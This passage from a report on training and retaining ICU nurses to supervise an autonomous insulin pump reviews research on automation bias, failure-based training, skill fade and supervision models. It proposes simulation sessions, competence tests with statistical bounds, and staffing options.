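The simplest method is to warn people that the machine may need their help, but a driving study shows that a short warning can have little effect. *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) describes how 49 experienced drivers made the same 30-minute commute in a simulator on five consecutive days. The car could drive itself for about 20 minutes of each trip. An information sheet told drivers that they might have to resume control "given appropriate notice". They could bring anything they liked to pass the time.

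On Monday, drivers spent almost 70% of the automated part of the trip looking at phones, books and laptops. By Friday the figure was over 80%. One driver slept on Wednesday and two on Friday. The car gave 60 seconds' notice before each planned handover, and as the week went on drivers increasingly used that minute to put their things away without hurrying.

On Thursday, thick fog disabled the car's sensors, and drivers had ten seconds to take over. Their trust in the car did not fall afterwards, and their acceptance of it was highest on Friday.

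The SAM team's 2020 paper says these drivers came to rely on the car within a week "even with training and specific instruction" on its limitations. The drivers received only a short notice, so this overstates their training. The researchers also allowed other activities, so a driver who read a book was not ignoring an instruction. No group had better training for comparison, so the study cannot show that training fails. Most of the reliance was already present on the first day, before the car had a track record.

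The study gives a reason to doubt one-off teaching. A nurse who hears a lecture about the pump's limits in January may have watched it dose correctly for hundreds of hours by March, and that experience may weaken the lecture's effect. In the fog, the car announced its problem and the drivers coped, which may be why they still trusted it. If every failure in a pump course comes with an alarm, nurses may learn to wait for the alarm.

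A later study from the same group suggests that training helps more when it tells people exactly what to do. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) compared two kinds of training in 24 drivers. One group read a user manual modelled on one for a car already on sale. The other worked through a narrated presentation about the driver's role, the limits of the automation and a takeover routine called CHAT: check yourself and your surroundings, assess the situation, then take over.

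| | User manual | Role and routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving and the handover | 16.8 | 47 |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 3 | 10 of 11 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 21.3 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Further time before they put their other activity aside | 11.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Trust rose after the drive among those who had read the manual and stayed level among those who had learned the routine. The two courses differed in both content and format, so it is unclear whether one or both caused the difference. The drivers came only once, and Shaw and colleagues left the question of how long the habits last to later studies.

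A nurse's equivalent routine might be to check the patient, the line and a separate blood sample, assess how much insulin is still active, and then set a manual rate. This would help when the pump alerts the nurse to take over. The car in the driving study always alerted the driver, so the results do not show whether such a routine helps people notice a fault without an alert.

### Practising with failures

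Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested training for unannounced failures more directly. Their 2008 paper, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself, much as an autonomous pump keeps blood sugar in range. When something broke, a computer aid normally raised an alarm and named the cause. Students could open gauges and graphs to check for themselves, but they had other tasks at the same time.

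All the students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. The researchers then introduced the aid, told the students that it could fail, and warned them to cross-check. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it did not report two of the ten training faults, and after each 20-minute block the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

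In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned | Warned, and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages in the first row represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

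The students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others on the second missed fault, because they had learned from the first one what they had not learned from the warning. Practising with failures lets nurses have that first bad experience in a simulator rather than with a patient on a ward.

The last row is the most important for designing a course. Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment in which trainees practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. A nurse who has practised only with wrong alerts may therefore keep trusting a pump that gives no alert. The course needs at least one example of each main kind of failure: a drifting sensor, a leaking line,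 a syringe at the wrong strength, a patient outside the design envelope, and an alert that gives the wrong reason.

*Misuse of automation*, a larger 2010 study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey with the same simulation, confirmed that experiencing a failure helps people catch a later one. All 88 students had passed a test of manual fault-finding, and the researchers told them to cross-check every diagnosis the aid gave. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had already met one followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

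The number of correct diagnoses the aid made before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, because a nurse will see a pump succeed far more often than it fails. But 20 correct diagnoses in two hours are a poor model of using a pump for several months.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to prove it wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what the gauges showed. Similarly, the low glucose in Keith's blood result went unnoticed. Nurses therefore need to learn to do the blood test and to make a habit of stating how the result compares with the display, aloud or in the notes, for example "Display 8, blood 5, difference 3."

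*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminating misses, since 2 of 11 students in one experiment and 2 of 44 in the other still missed a failure after experiencing one. But they also show that misses can become much rarer. Simple practice may not help because more hours with a machine that works correctly give people no experience of its failures.

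### Studying examples of right and wrong output

Studying examples takes less time than simulation, and a nurse could work through dozens on a tablet. Sujan and colleagues recommended such tutorials in 2022, but the experiment they cited, on fake hotel reviews, supports the idea only modestly.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked 480 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had only imagined a stay. A computer model could do this with 86% accuracy. Some participants had no training, while others read a list of rules, worked through ten examples, or did both. For each example, they gave their own answer, then saw the correct one, the model's prediction and the words that led to that prediction.

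People who had done a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than people without training. Only two of the five tutorials were clearly better than no training. In a second experiment with another 480 people, live help from the model during the task raised accuracy to about 70%.

The tutorials could not teach anyone to recognise the model's mistakes, because the model had classified all ten examples correctly. Lai and colleagues had not planned this. They took the examples from the model's training data, on which models usually do better than on new data. A manufacturer that built a pump course from its own development records could make the same mistake without noticing.

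Participants liked the tutorials much more than the results justified. Almost three quarters called them useful, and 90% said this of the version that combined rules with examples, although it was no more effective than the others. A hospital that judged its pump course by feedback forms could easily keep one that teaches poorly.

Another problem, found in interviews with 16 students, was that many memorised signs without understanding them. They learned that the word "Chicago" pointed to a fake review but did not know why. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. A nurse could likewise memorise "rising dose means sensor drift" and then stop the pump when an infection was causing the rise.

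Training could use pairs of cases that look the same on the display but have different causes. For example, a drifting sensor and a worsening infection might show the same trend and differ only in the blood result. The nurse has to choose an action before seeing the answer, and the teacher then explains why the same trend had two causes.

### Recent trials with doctors and nurses

Most recent research on AI training for health staff measures knowledge or attitudes. The clearest exception is a trial of doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers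 had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three altered cases accounted for all of it, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

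Doctors were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of teaching, including some on this problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped or by how much.

Two newer studies try additions to the teaching. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial of a prompt meant to make doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the AI's advice. All 72 participants already had AI training, so the trial tests only the prompt. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture on AI's limits for second-year medical students, followed by a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot that gave them a chance to make the mistake the lecture described.

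The nursing studies are mostly surveys. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, nurses who attended AI training four or five times a year had the highest literacy scores, and those who attended three times or fewer had the lowest. *Clinical nurses as digital guardians* found higher "digital resilience" among nurses with AI training, and cites a survey of 901 nurses in China in which only 14% had received such training. In both cases, interest in AI could lead nurses to training rather than result from it, since nurses who are already interested may be more likely to sign up. Neither result shows whether trained nurses catch more errors.

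The methods therefore suit different parts of a pump course:

| Method | What changed in the experiments | Best use in a pump course |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Most drivers still looked elsewhere, and most warned students missed the first silent fault | An introduction, never the whole course |
| Teaching a role and a routine | Drivers prepared sooner and looked around more | Takeovers that the pump requests |
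| Examples with answers | A small gain in accuracy, with no training on the model's errors | Telling similar trends apart, if the examples include failures |
| Practice with failures and feedback | Far fewer misses, but only for the kind of failure practised | Faults that trigger no alarm |
| Full simulation with fault injection | No direct trial with an autonomous pump | Practising the whole sequence, from noticing a fault to taking over |

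### A simulation session on the insulin pump

Full simulation takes the most staff time, so it should cover what quicker methods cannot. Jaffri, Koo and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research in *Digital Health Technologies in Professional Healthcare Training* that simulation teaches more through clear goals, repeated practice, feedback and increasing difficulty than through realism. Their own framework is untested, but this conclusion is useful for a hospital with a small budget, because an ordinary mannequin, a tablet that imitates the pump's screen and prepared blood results would be enough.

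The session below is an invented example that lasts about two hours. The nurse looks after two simulated patients, one on the insulin pump with a target of 8 mmol/L. In the first three parts, each five-minute round stands for an hourly check, and the clock then jumps to the next hour. Unit rules require a separate blood sample every four hours, but the nurse can take one sooner.

| Part | What happens | What the nurse should do |
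|---|---|---|
| Normal running (4 rounds) | A doctor has increased the feed, and the dose rises from 2 to 3 units an hour. The blood sample agrees with the display. | Leave the pump running |
| Hidden fault (up to 8 rounds) | The sensor starts to read too high, by another 0.5 mmol/L each hour. The display stays at 8, the dose keeps rising and no alarm sounds. | Take the scheduled blood sample in the fourth round, see that 6 is well below the display, and end automatic control |
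| False alarm (2 rounds) | With a new sensor in place and automatic control back on, the pump warns that its readings may be unreliable. The blood sample agrees with the display. | Check, then leave automatic control on |
| Takeover (15 minutes, in real time) | The insulin line leaks. Blood sugar climbs to 14, the dose reaches its maximum and the pump asks for help. | Find the leak, choose a safe manual rate, and plan the next blood test |
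| Debrief (30 minutes) | The nurse and the instructor go through the recording. | Explain what each decision rested on |

The first two parts look alike on the pump's screen, so the nurse can tell them apart only by knowing about the feed and comparing the blood sample with the display. In the fourth round of the hidden fault, the other patient's ventilator alarm sounds just as the sample is due. A nurse who handles the fault in a quiet room may still miss it when someone else needs help.

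A nurse who overlooks the result of 6 gets another chance to catch the fault in the eighth round, when true blood sugar has fallen to 4. The instructor then ends this part, whatever the nurse has done, without revealing the fault yet.

By the time the nurse takes over, the leak has pushed the pump's rate far too high, so it is a tempting mistake to reconnect the line and copy that rate.

The debrief should start with the nurse's own account, because people find it hard to remember what they believed once they know the answer. The instructor then replays the display with the true blood sugar drawn underneath, so the nurse can see the displayed line separate from the true one, and asks what information was available at each point. If the ventilator alarm caused the miss, the unit may need to add a second person or a reminder for the four-hourly blood test, which otherwise depends on one nurse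 not being interrupted.

The next session needs a different fault and a different order of events. Otherwise the nurse will learn to expect sensor drift after the fourth blood test. The Berlin experiments also suggest that practice with one kind of failure is unlikely to protect against another.

### Why normal runs matter

If every training session contains a fault, the best strategy is to stop the pump early and look for the fault. A nurse who did that on a ward would repeatedly interrupt good treatment. Sessions without a fault teach nurses what correct dosing looks like, including the odd but harmless changes a pump makes as it adapts to its patient.

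They also guard against excessive distrust, a side effect of failure training. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust dropped sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. It recovered slowly over the next ten correct ones but never reached the level of students who had started with a working aid. The training is meant to instill some caution, but too much leads to needless overrides, which were already common among the intensive care doctors in the dosing simulation.

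A reasonable course makes most simulated runs normal and includes whole sessions without a fault, so that nurses cannot assume that one is coming. A fault in every run would make the course cheap but teach nurses to expect one. Copying the real fault rate would be too expensive for any hospital. If a real pump had a hidden fault in 1 shift out of 100, for example, the course would need 100 simulated shifts for each fault. The hospital should also tell nurses that the simulator fails far more often than the real pump.

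### Testing whether a nurse can do it

Completing a course does not show that a nurse can catch a failing pump. A test of that skill has to measure how many faults the nurse catches, how often the nurse overrides a pump that is working correctly, and how long the nurse takes to act. A hypothetical example shows why all three measures are needed. Three nurses each supervised ten runs with a sensor fault and ten normal runs.

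| | Faults caught | Needless overrides | True blood sugar when the nurse typically acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 |
| Nurse B | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 |
| Nurse C | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3.5 |

B is the safest supervisor of the three, although the one missed fault still needs a debrief. A and C look better than B on faults alone, but A stops almost every pump, and C acts only when the patient is already in danger.

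To avoid passing someone like C, the examiner has to set a time limit beforehand and count any later catch as a miss. The limit depends on the drug and the fault. With the drifting sensor, a nurse who acts by the fourth hour has plenty of time. With noradrenaline and a frozen pressure reading, the limit would be a few minutes.

The term "needless override" also needs a careful definition. Ending automatic control or changing the dose without any evidence of a fault should count against the nurse, but taking an extra blood sample from a normal patient should not, because it adds little burden.

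**How much a perfect score proves.** Ten out of ten sounds conclusive, but it leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose a nurse really misses 26% of faults, and so catches 74%. The chance of catching ten in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on ten faults therefore cannot rule out a true miss rate as high as 26%. For n faults, all of them caught, the general formula is:

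highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test result | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 caught | 45% |
| 10 of 10 caught | 26% |
| 30 of 30 caught | 10% |
| 59 of 59 caught | 5% |
| 29 of 30 caught | 15% |

The same formula applies to needless overrides. A nurse who leaves the pump alone in all ten normal runs could still have a true needless-override rate of up to 26%.

Short cases on a screen can test a nurse on 30 faults without the weeks that 30 full simulations would take. If each case takes four minutes, a nurse can work through 30 faults and 30 normal runs in four hours, split over two or three sessions. The hospital can then use one or two full simulations to check that the nurse can also find the leak, take the blood sample and set a safe manual rate while another patient needs attention. The screen cases measure detection fairly precisely but under artificial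 conditions, and the simulations give a rough measure of the whole job.

Pooling results across a unit gives a more precise average but can hide individual nurses who miss many faults. Suppose 30 nurses each face ten faults and together catch 285 of the 300, a miss rate of 5%. Every nurse may miss a fault now and then, or three nurses may have missed half of theirs while the other 27 caught everything. In the second case, those three need more training before they supervise a pump alone.

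All of these figures are valid only if the test faults resemble real ones. A test made up of thirty sensor drifts measures only how well a nurse detects sensor drift. Nurses also know they are being tested, so they will probably be more alert than at four in the morning on an ordinary shift. The miss rate on the ward may well be higher than the test suggests.

No published standard sets the score a nurse needs to supervise an autonomous pump, so the hospital has to decide. A sensible first step is to estimate how often the pump is likely to fail and how much harm a missed fault would do before the next planned check.

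### Retesting, and what a software update changes

Nobody knows how long the effects of failure training last in nurses. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had met an early failure were still checking more thoroughly when the session ended two hours later, opening 97% of the relevant gauges compared with 92% for the others. A hospital could measure the decline by retesting separate groups of nurses after one, three and six months, then use the results to set the training interval for everyone. Until it has those results, a short hidden-fault exercise every few months is a safer guess than an annual lecture. Nurses also need practice in dosing insulin by hand, on a separate schedule.

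An update can immediately make earlier training wrong. For example, Shaw and colleagues cite reports that Boeing 737 Max pilots received only brief, self-administered computer training, which left out a newly added automatic system. That system then failed in two fatal crashes. Pilots can hardly supervise a system they haven't been told about, though training was only one of the alleged causes of the crashes.

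How much retesting a pump update requires depends on what it changes:

- **The dosing.** Nurses need new examples of normal running, because what used to be a warning sign may now be correct, and the reverse. If the new version makes larger swings, as ADIVA did, nurses have to know whether to expect them.
- **The alerts.** Suppose the old version called for help after 30 minutes at the maximum dose and the new one waits for 60. A nurse who relies on the old timing will take the silence as good news. This change calls for a fresh takeover exercise.
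- **The patients or sensors.** If the manufacturer approves the pump for a new group of patients or a new sensor, nurses need cases that test the new limits.
- **Nothing the nurse would see or do differently.** A security fix that leaves dosing, alerts and screens alone needs only a notice, provided that the manufacturer has confirmed this by testing.

Before using an updated pump on patients, a hospital can test whether nurses still catch its failures by giving a small group of them the same set of faults on the old and new versions, with half the nurses starting on each version. If they catch 57 of 60 faults on the old version and 45 of 60 on the new one, the update has made the pump harder to supervise, even if its dosing is more accurate. The hospital should then delay the update until the manufacturer improves the display or every nurse has had further training.

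This works only if the software changes in distinct steps. Some interviewees in Sujan and colleagues' 2022 paper suggested locking the algorithm, training a separate copy on data from the wards, and releasing that copy after extensive testing. The hospital could then retrain staff at each release. Sujan and colleagues note that locking may not suit every case, such as when the software has to adapt quickly to something new. If a pump's general dosing rules changed continuously, a nurse who passed the test in March could be supervising different software in June without being told. The hospital would have to retest nurses on a fixed schedule, using recent recordings from its own pumps, and the manufacturer would have to report how much the dosing had changed since the last test.

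## How can nurses keep the skills they need when the pump stops?

Catching a fault does little good if the nurse who takes over from the pump can no longer choose a safe dose. Nurses who work with an autonomous pump every day get little practice at choosing doses, and they will usually need the skill at a difficult moment.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators must still handle emergencies, but they no longer do the routine work that gave them practice.

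Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched a machine for a long time may perform like a beginner. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice also has trouble telling whether an odd response comes from a fault in the process or from their own mistake.

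Bainbridge thought classroom teaching could not replace practice, because people remember knowledge when they use it often and see the results. She also noted a concern that the first supervisors of an automated system rely on skills they learned doing the job by hand, which later generations will not have.

The clinicians whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about an autonomous insulin pump, and some had seen colleagues' skills decline after earlier systems arrived. They expected the pump to take over three tasks:

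- **Calculating the dose.** Even nurses who do this regularly sometimes subtract a change they should have added, as the Johns Hopkins simulation showed.
- **Reading the trend.** A blood sugar of 9 mmol/L that is falling by 2 an hour calls for less insulin than a steady 9.
- **Adjusting the rate.** A nurse has to know how long to wait for an effect. One who raises the rate from 3 to 5 units an hour, sees no change after 20 minutes and goes up to 7 may push blood sugar far too low.

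### What airline pilots kept and lost

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. Some of the best evidence on which skills fade comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and, without telling the pilots, disabled the warnings for instrument failures.

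| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Following the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 courses |
| Keeping to the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 speeds (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Finding the point for abandoning a landing, without the navigation computer | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Holding altitude when their own altimeter was wrong | 12 of 16 pilots |
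| Avoiding a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot and the steering-guidance display both turned off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, what came next and which instrument to rely on. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude.

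The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the errors. The thinking tasks may simply have been harder. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same difference between hand skills and thinking skills.

A nurse would probably show a similar split. If only the insulin pump is autonomous, the nurse still loads syringes and programmes pumps for the patient's other infusions, so those skills stay in use. But the nurse would get much less practice at judging how much insulin the patient needs at a given moment.

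### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known clinical study of deskilling, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 experienced doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera. They worked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI that pointed out growths, and the AI was on or off depending on the day. The study compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after.

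Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed to other possible causes. He noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

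The study's numbers support that doubt. Doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations, or 47%, without AI, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before AI was introduced. A change in workload or in the patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. So could a habit of waiting for the AI to mark a growth, if it carried over to examinations without AI.

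A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. It analysed 4,712 matched patients at one Japanese hospital over three years. Half of the examination units had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better even without its help, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Neither study randomised doctors to work with or without AI, and Budzyń's team has since described its study as generating a hypothesis.

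There is no direct evidence about nurses. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched in 2026 for studies of clinicians' skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish one. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul said they would accept AI advice only if they could check it against the patient and override it. One said, "I always feel that I must check everything." The study did not measure whether nurses keep the skill needed for such checking.

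### Why a rusty nurse is also a weaker supervisor

Nurses need to be able to estimate the right dose even while the pump is running, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the pump's dose with.

In the hypothetical case of the drifting sensor, the insulin rate creeps up from 2 units an hour while the displayed glucose stays on target. A nurse who expects this patient to need 2 units an hour will become suspicious sooner if that estimate is more precise.

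| Difference from 2 units/h that would make the nurse suspicious | When the pump reaches it | True blood sugar by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 hours | 6.5 |
| 1 | 6 hours | 5 |
| 2 | 10 hours | 3 |

A well-practised nurse might question the dose while the patient is still well, but a nurse who would accept anything up to 4 units an hour has no reason to question it until the patient is in danger.

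A scheduled blood test would reveal this sensor fault even if the nurse could not estimate a dose. But the test would miss a syringe filled at twice the usual drug concentration, because the pump adjusts for it. The only sign may be an unexpectedly low dose.

If a hospital installs a computer because it doses better than people, a person's disagreement does not show that the computer is wrong. Bainbridge, who raised this difficulty with checking, concluded that a supervisor can judge only whether a decision is broadly acceptable. A rough estimate is enough for that, and a pump dose far from the estimate is a reason to start the usual checks.

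### Scheduled manual shifts

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In a reply to the Polish study with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommended that clinicians have periods of ordinary work or simulation with the AI off.

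When nurses choose insulin doses themselves to stay in practice, they may control the patient's blood glucose less well than they would with software. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) gives an estimate of the difference from a trial of 1,550 intensive care patients in Belgium and the Netherlands. For half the patients, nurses chose the dose themselves, following local guidelines. For the other half, software advised the nurses, who could overrule it. The typical patient's blood glucose was in the target range 47.1% of the time with nurses alone and 67.0% of the time with the software.

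If an autonomous pump had the same advantage, a patient would spend about 2.4 more hours outside the target range during a 12-hour manual shift than with the pump. If each of the roughly 100 nurses in the SAM project's intensive care unit did one four-hour manual session a month, patients would spend about 80 extra hours a month outside the range.

Much of that time might do little harm. Severe low blood sugar was about equally rare in both groups (1.2% and 0.9% of patients), and infections, length of stay and deaths did not differ. But these nurses dosed insulin as part of their normal work, and nurses who had spent a year watching a pump might do worse. Skill seems to matter, because the software's advantage was smallest in Leuven, where nurses had long experience of tight blood sugar control.

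A hospital could make manual shifts, in which nurses set the insulin rate themselves, safer by choosing stable patients, testing their blood more often and having the pump calculate its own rate in the background and sound an alarm if the nurse's rate is far from it. But stable patients are easier to manage than the patients nurses are likely to face in a real takeover. Nobody seems to have tested manual shifts with an autonomous insulin pump.

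### Predicting the dose first

A safer option is for the nurse to estimate the right dose before looking at the pump's. The pump stays in control, so the estimate doesn't affect the patient's treatment. The nurse could make an estimate at each blood test, every four hours. Three estimates would take about four minutes of a 12-hour shift if each took as long as a manual calculation in the simulation by Rosen and colleagues.

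Nurses should predict the dose from the separate blood result and the patient's condition and treatment. If they start from the pump's last dose, a fault that slowly raises the dose will raise their estimates too, because they will expect 2.5 after a rate of 2.4. They should also write down each estimate so they can see if the gap between their estimates and the pump's doses is growing.

Reading trends in blood sugar is worth practising, because a fixed rule can miss a rapid drop. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* (Alm-Kruse, Bull and Laake, 2008) describes an insulin protocol in Oslo that treated a fall of 50% between blood tests as a warning. When nurses tested often, blood sugar could drop quickly without falling by half between two tests, so the protocol did not flag the danger. A nurse who looked at several results together could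 have seen the drop.

Predicting first hasn't been tested as a way to keep nurses' skills, and it has two likely weaknesses. It could turn into paperwork because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. It also adds work, and Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Asking for only a few predictions a shift should avoid most of the extra work.

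The unit could also use the written estimates to notice that the skill was fading before anyone needed it in an emergency. For example, nurses' estimates might typically be within 0.5 units an hour of a dose that later checks supported, but off by 1.5 a year later.

### Simulation refreshers

Simulation lets nurses practise difficult takeovers without risk to a patient, and a hospital can combine it with fault-injection training. The main cost is staff time. Four two-hour sessions a year for 100 nurses would take 800 hours, plus the instructors' time. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, though faults that develop over time need one that changes as the trainee watches. A simulator for insulin would have to show the delay between a new rate and its effect.

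The pilot study suggests that some refresher training may not work. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the other pilots in any of the three instrument failures. The numbers are small, and the pilots described their own training. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures. They recommended more frequent practice of the thinking tasks or more active monitoring, but tested neither.

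On this evidence, a sensible plan would have nurses make predictions at every scheduled blood test and practise a simulated takeover every few months. Only nurses whose estimates were getting worse would do manual sessions with patients. Nurses who join after the pump arrives have no manual skill to maintain, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots had already mastered hand-flying. New nurses would therefore need to learn insulin dosing by hand, with an experienced colleague, before they supervised a pump.

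### Which skills could a unit safely lose?

Not every skill is worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues, several of whom work in intensive care, say that when a tool reliably takes over a task, people practise it less and turn their attention to something else, as they did with calculators. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or misleading.

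Nurses often got the manual tables wrong in the Johns Hopkins simulation, so few patients would suffer if nurses forgot how to use them, provided a separate calculator was always available. This is a good argument for giving up the arithmetic, but not the rough estimate of what a patient needs, because nurses use that estimate to supervise the pump while it is working.

A backup also needs to fail independently of the pump. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for about one hour a year. If half of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the hospital network, that rises to about 44 hours. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, gave cyber-attacks as an example of how AI support could suddenly disappear. An attack or a faulty update could also stop every pump in a unit at once,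 so one spare calculator would not be enough.

A reliable backup for insulin could consist of ordinary pumps, a blood gas analyser, a calculator that works without the network, and a printed protocol that staff have rehearsed. The protocol needs attention even before the autonomous pump arrives. In *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, a 2026 survey, nurses reported different practices for when to start insulin, how to measure blood sugar and how often to test it before it was stable.

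The drug determines how much manual skill the unit must keep. Bainbridge recommended letting a system shut itself down if stopping is simple and has minor consequences. Most patients can go without insulin for the few minutes a nurse needs to find the protocol and test their blood, although someone with type 1 diabetes cannot be without it for long. A patient who depends on noradrenaline cannot wait while a nurse relearns how to adjust it. For failures too fast for a person to handle, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the system should not be built.

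## Who should supervise the pump, and who answers for a missed failure?

A nurse who can still dose insulin by hand also needs time to check the pump and permission to stop it. Both depend on how the hospital organises supervision. The hospital could leave the job to the bedside nurse, add a specialist nurse who supports the whole unit, or have someone in another room or building watch many pumps at once.

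### Three ways to organise supervision

The bedside nurse is the only one of the three certain to see the patient. Sujan and colleagues found in the SAM interviews that intensive care nurses often spend a whole shift with one patient and feel responsible for that patient's treatment. The drawback is that each nurse sees very few pumps.

Suppose each of the 16 beds in the SAM project's intensive care unit has one autonomous insulin pump, and a software update introduces a hidden fault that appears about once in 200 pump-shifts (one pump running for 12 hours). A nurse who works 140 shifts a year, with one patient at a time, would meet the fault about once in 17 months and might well blame the patient's infection. Across the unit, the fault would occur about every six days.

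An AI nurse specialist could notice those cases. The SAM team suggested this role in 2020, and the University of York lists new AI specialist roles among the project's recommendations to healthcare providers, but neither describes the specialist's daily work in detail. The specialist might collect every comparison between a pump's display and a separate blood test, look for recurring gaps, run the fault drills, try out updates and give second opinions.

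The main difficulty with a specialist role is covering all the hours the pumps run. A full-time nurse in the English health service works 37.5 hours a week, or 22% of the 168 hours needed. Covering every hour would take four and a half full-time posts, and more to allow for holidays and sickness. A unit with one specialist would have nobody in the role for most nights and weekends. Bedside nurses might also check the pumps less carefully if they assumed the specialist had already looked.

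One remote monitoring centre can cover several hospitals day and night. But its staff can't see the patient, the line or the syringe, so they have to ask the bedside nurse to look. In the experiment by Morey and his colleagues, nurses rated patients they could not visit, and misleading AI predictions badly distorted their judgement.

| | Bedside nurse | AI specialist nurse, one unit | Remote centre, ten units |
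|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps watched | 1 | 16 | 160 |
| Sees the patient | Yes | On request | No |
| How often the example fault occurs on those pumps | Every 17 months | Every 6 days | 1.6 times a day |
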